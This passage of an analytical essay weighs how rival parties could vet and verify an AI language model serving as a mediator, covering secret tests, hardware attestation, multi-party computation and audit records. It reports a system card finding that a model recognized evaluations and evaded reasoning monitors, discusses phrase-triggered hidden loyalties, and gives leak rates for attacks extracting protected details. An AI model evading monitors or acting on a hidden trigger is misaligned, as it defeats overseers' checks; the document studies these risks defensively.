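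A second model would be more useful for a narrower job. Two models could separately turn the same caucus into a form listing the party's priorities and limits. The party could then correct any differences between the two forms before a short conventional program chose the proposal. An open model with jointly supervised final training seems most practical for the first model. The second could come from a different country, since it would not decide the terms.

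### Testing in secret

Each side would want to keep its tests from the other, and from the model's maker, who could otherwise train the model to pass them. In *TRUCE* (2024), a system built by Rajore, Chandran and colleagues at Microsoft, a model's owner and a test's owner each send encrypted files to a protected machine, which decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the results. Testing a model with 7 billion parameters took about 1% longer this way than on an ordinary machine. Rivals could therefore test even a closed model without seeing its weights or revealing their questions.

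Each side might still worry that the other's tests were nonsense, or that the other would replace them after seeing the results. Rajore and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, which works like a locked box. Each side locks away all its tests in advance, and the other opens 100 at random. If all 100 are sound, the other side can conclude that at least 95% of the full set is sound, because a worse set would have at most a 0.6% chance of passing. The 100 opened tests are no longer secret, however. The check also can't show that the set is balanced, since a side could fill it entirely with reasonable disputes that suit its case.

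Testers could use simulated disputes to detect a much smaller bias than two states would notice in their real deals. If a mediator gave one side the larger share in 52% of cases instead of 50%, testers would need roughly 5,000 disputes to detect it reliably. Software could handle that many, and the testers could swap the parties' names, languages and tone between runs. But if a hidden loyalty affected the model in only one dispute in a million, for example when a certain phrase appears, 5,000 random tests would have a 0.5% chance of finding it.

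The model may also recognize that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a clean written record of the model's reasoning isn't conclusive either, though these findings don't show that the model would cheat in a negotiation.

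Rivals could make tests harder to recognize by mixing invented disputes with real ones throughout the talks. A model without memory could not compare them, although a lack of detail in the invented ones might still reveal them. Each side would have to prepare convincing false secrets, and the other side would need a way to tell a test from a real offer afterwards. Governments with experienced intelligence services would find this easier than most.

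If behaviour is not enough, the parties might try to examine the model's internal workings, using methods from a field called interpretability. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that methods for translating a model's internal activity into text are proving workable, and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, and the team says its tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. With an open model, the rivals could each apply their own tools and compare results. A suspicious finding would be a good reason to reject the model, but finding nothing would not show that it was fair.

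### Proving which model is running

Once both sides have approved a version, it is easy to freeze. A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing even one number in the model changes the code. If the two sides' codes match, they have the same model. They would also need to fix the prompt, the form, the program that chooses a proposal, and any random numbers. Otherwise, an operator could rerun the mediator with new random numbers until it got a proposal it liked. To prevent this, the program could draw its random choices from secret numbers supplied by both sides, much like the joint lottery in Fey and Ramsay's proof.

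The parties then need to know that the approved version is running. A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a running program, even from the machine's owner. It can also provide attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program it has loaded. A party sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs it together with the program's hash, using a key that never leaves the hardware. The party checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. Because the random number is fresh, the party can tell that the answer is not a recording of an earlier one.

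Attestation proves which model ran, but not whether that model is fair. A mediator that always favoured the seller would still produce a valid certificate. But attestation can show the parties that the model mediating their talks is the one they tested, so what they learned during vetting still applies. In Casella and colleagues' laboratory game, players had to trust that the computer followed the rule on the screen, and attestation could have given them proof.

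The inspection also covers a lot of software besides the model. Britain and Norway wrote the code for their instrument twice, once in an ordinary programming language and once in a language much closer to machine code, to learn which was easier to check. A language model depends on far more code, some of it owned by companies that do not publish it. Shumailov and colleagues therefore think running such a system in secure hardware effectively limits the parties to open models and open infrastructure.

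Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working system of this kind. It signs a record of the model, each private input, the prompt and the answer, so a party can later confirm, without seeing anyone else's input, that its own was used. They tested it on answering outsiders' questions about a private document, finding categories shared by several parties' private collections, and searching a private database.

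Secure hardware alone did not keep the secrets. It prevents the operator from reading the model's memory, but a party can simply persuade the model to reveal something in its answer. Duddu and He therefore added two defences. They trained the model to withhold protected details even while an adversary was disturbing its internal activity, and they had another model check every answer and rewrite it if it gave something away. These are the shares of answers that revealed a protected detail, directly or in paraphrase, when outsiders questioned the private document:

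| Model | Attack, no defences | Attack, both defences | Indirect request, no defences | Indirect request, both defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 3% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 1% | 49% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 2% | 66% | 3% |

This is a large improvement, but a rate of 3% is high if a party can keep trying. At least one of fifty independent attempts would succeed about 78% of the time. The true rates may also be higher, because Qwen3-8B both checked the answers and judged whether any paraphrased secrets had got through, so it could have missed the same ones twice. A simple text search for literal copies found similarly low rates, which is reassuring about that kind of leak.

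The protected details were names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that an automatic detector found in the text. Duddu and He acknowledge that their figures leave out anything the detector missed. A lowest acceptable price was not among these categories, although a party could presumably add it. Duddu and He also dropped questions whose correct answer was sensitive, so they didn't test cases where a useful answer would reveal a secret. Such cases come up constantly in mediation, because a price of £97,500 is useful only if it reflects what the two firms have told the mediator in confidence.

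A model took two to three seconds to answer a question about the document. Checking the answer added about nine seconds, and rewriting it, when necessary, took another 29. The attestations added less than 0.2% to the running time in all three tasks, and measuring the model at the start took about a minute. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, the models scored up to about five percentage points lower. All of them had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so that everything would fit on one graphics chip. Duddu and He expect larger models to work too but have not tested them. None of their tasks was a negotiation.

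### Weak points of secure hardware

The parties have to trust whoever made the chips. The prototype relied on Intel and Nvidia, both American companies, to certify that the hardware was genuine. Anyone who obtained their signing keys could certify a fake machine. China would have good reason to refuse this arrangement in talks with the United States, and the United States would presumably refuse hardware certified by a Chinese company. Dismantling randomly chosen servers would help expose changes made to individual machines, but not a flaw the manufacturer had built into every chip. A modern processor is also far harder to inspect than the British and Norwegian instrument, whose electronics were standard commercial parts.

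Secure hardware can leak secrets even when its software is sound. A program's running time, power use or electromagnetic signal may vary with its input, and someone measuring these could work out part of a secret. Researchers call these side channels and have found several in existing products. Duddu and He closed one by making every answer take the same time regardless of length, but did not study other side channels. Shumailov and colleagues warned that the memory of the graphics chips then available lacked the protection found in secure processors, and that clearing a chip between uses could require turning off the power. The 2026 prototype used one of the chips they named, Nvidia's H100.

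Whoever houses the machine has the best opportunity to measure or tamper with it. There is no established practice for who should run such a system. Rivals could put it in a third country, under seals and guards from both sides, though they should probably rehearse this first, given that the seals peeled in 2009. The host could still cut the power when it suited them. A second machine elsewhere would protect against that, but it would also give attackers a second target.

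### Replacing the machine with cryptography

Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic method that lets parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own input hidden, so they don't have to trust any machine or third party. Suppose the two firms want the midpoint of the buyer's limit, £110,000, and the seller's, £85,000. Working in thousands, the buyer splits 110 into 67 and 43, keeps the 67 and sends the 43 to the seller. The seller splits 85 into 31 and 54, keeps the 31 and sends the 54 to the buyer. The buyer adds 67 and 54 to get 121, and the seller adds 43 and 31 to get 74. They exchange these totals, add them to get 195, and halve the result to get 97.5, or £97,500. If each firm chooses its split at random (in practice, from a suitable range of numbers), the number it sends reveals nothing about its limit. Each firm can still work out the other's limit from the midpoint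 and its own limit, because cryptography hides the calculation but not what people can infer from the answer.

Additions like this are cheap. Multiplications and comparisons require the parties to exchange more messages, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every word. Rajore and colleagues measured the difference for a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,153 tests:

| Where the test ran | Time per test | Data sent for all the tests |
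|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine run by a trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | 26 GB |
| Secure hardware | 0.054 seconds | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 GB |

Each test required the model to supply one missing word. If every further word took as long, a 300-word proposal would take about an hour. Another system that Duddu and He cite needed about five minutes per word or part of a word, so the same proposal would take more than a day. Two governments could wait that long for a treaty draft, but not for every reply in a conversation. The faster system also assumes that both sides follow the protocol. Some versions withstand cheating, but rivals would have to accept any extra time or computing they require.

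A mixed design looks more practical. Each side could run its own copy of the approved language model on its own premises and use it to record its priorities and limits on a form. The two sides would then use multi-party computation only to choose a deal from the forms. Shumailov and colleagues expect cryptography to be more efficient than a language model for such small calculations. No prose would leave either side's premises, and neither side would need to trust the other's chips. But the buyer's model could not ask questions based on what the seller had said, and nobody could tell whether a party had altered its form. A party could also lie to a shared mediator, but that mediator might be able to challenge the lie.

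### Records and the right to leave

The British and Norwegian instrument deleted its readings at once, which protected the host but left nothing to examine later. A mediator that kept no records would likewise make a suspicious proposal difficult to investigate, but keeping full records would create a file containing both sides' secrets. The parties could encrypt the file and split the key so that neither could open it alone. This is technically easy, but a party that had benefited from a biased proposal could refuse to provide its half.

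The system would be safer if it kept only a signed hash of each caucus and each side stored its own record. If the parties later agreed to an audit, each could prove what it had told the mediator, and an auditor could rerun the frozen program on the same inputs. Each hash needs a secret random number mixed in, or a seller could hash every plausible price and see which result matched the buyer's. The audit could show that the approved program had produced the proposal, but the proposal's fairness would still depend on the rule the parties had chosen and on whether their statements were true.

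Either party should be able to leave at any stage. In MacArthur and colleagues' scheme, the two sides are on an equal footing partly because either can veto the instrument. A party that leaves before the caucuses begin has revealed only its tests and perhaps its definition of fairness. One that leaves later would want the program to erase what it had disclosed. Attestation can show that the program includes an instruction to erase it, but not that nobody read the memory through a side channel first.

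A party could also join the vetting only to learn how to exploit the model, then leave and use that knowledge against others who rely on it. It could learn much of this without joining if the model were open. But the maker of a closed model and the other party would have to decide how much access to allow before they knew whether the talks would take place. If they allowed as little as the hosts did in 2010, the vetting would give them almost no basis for deciding whether to go ahead.
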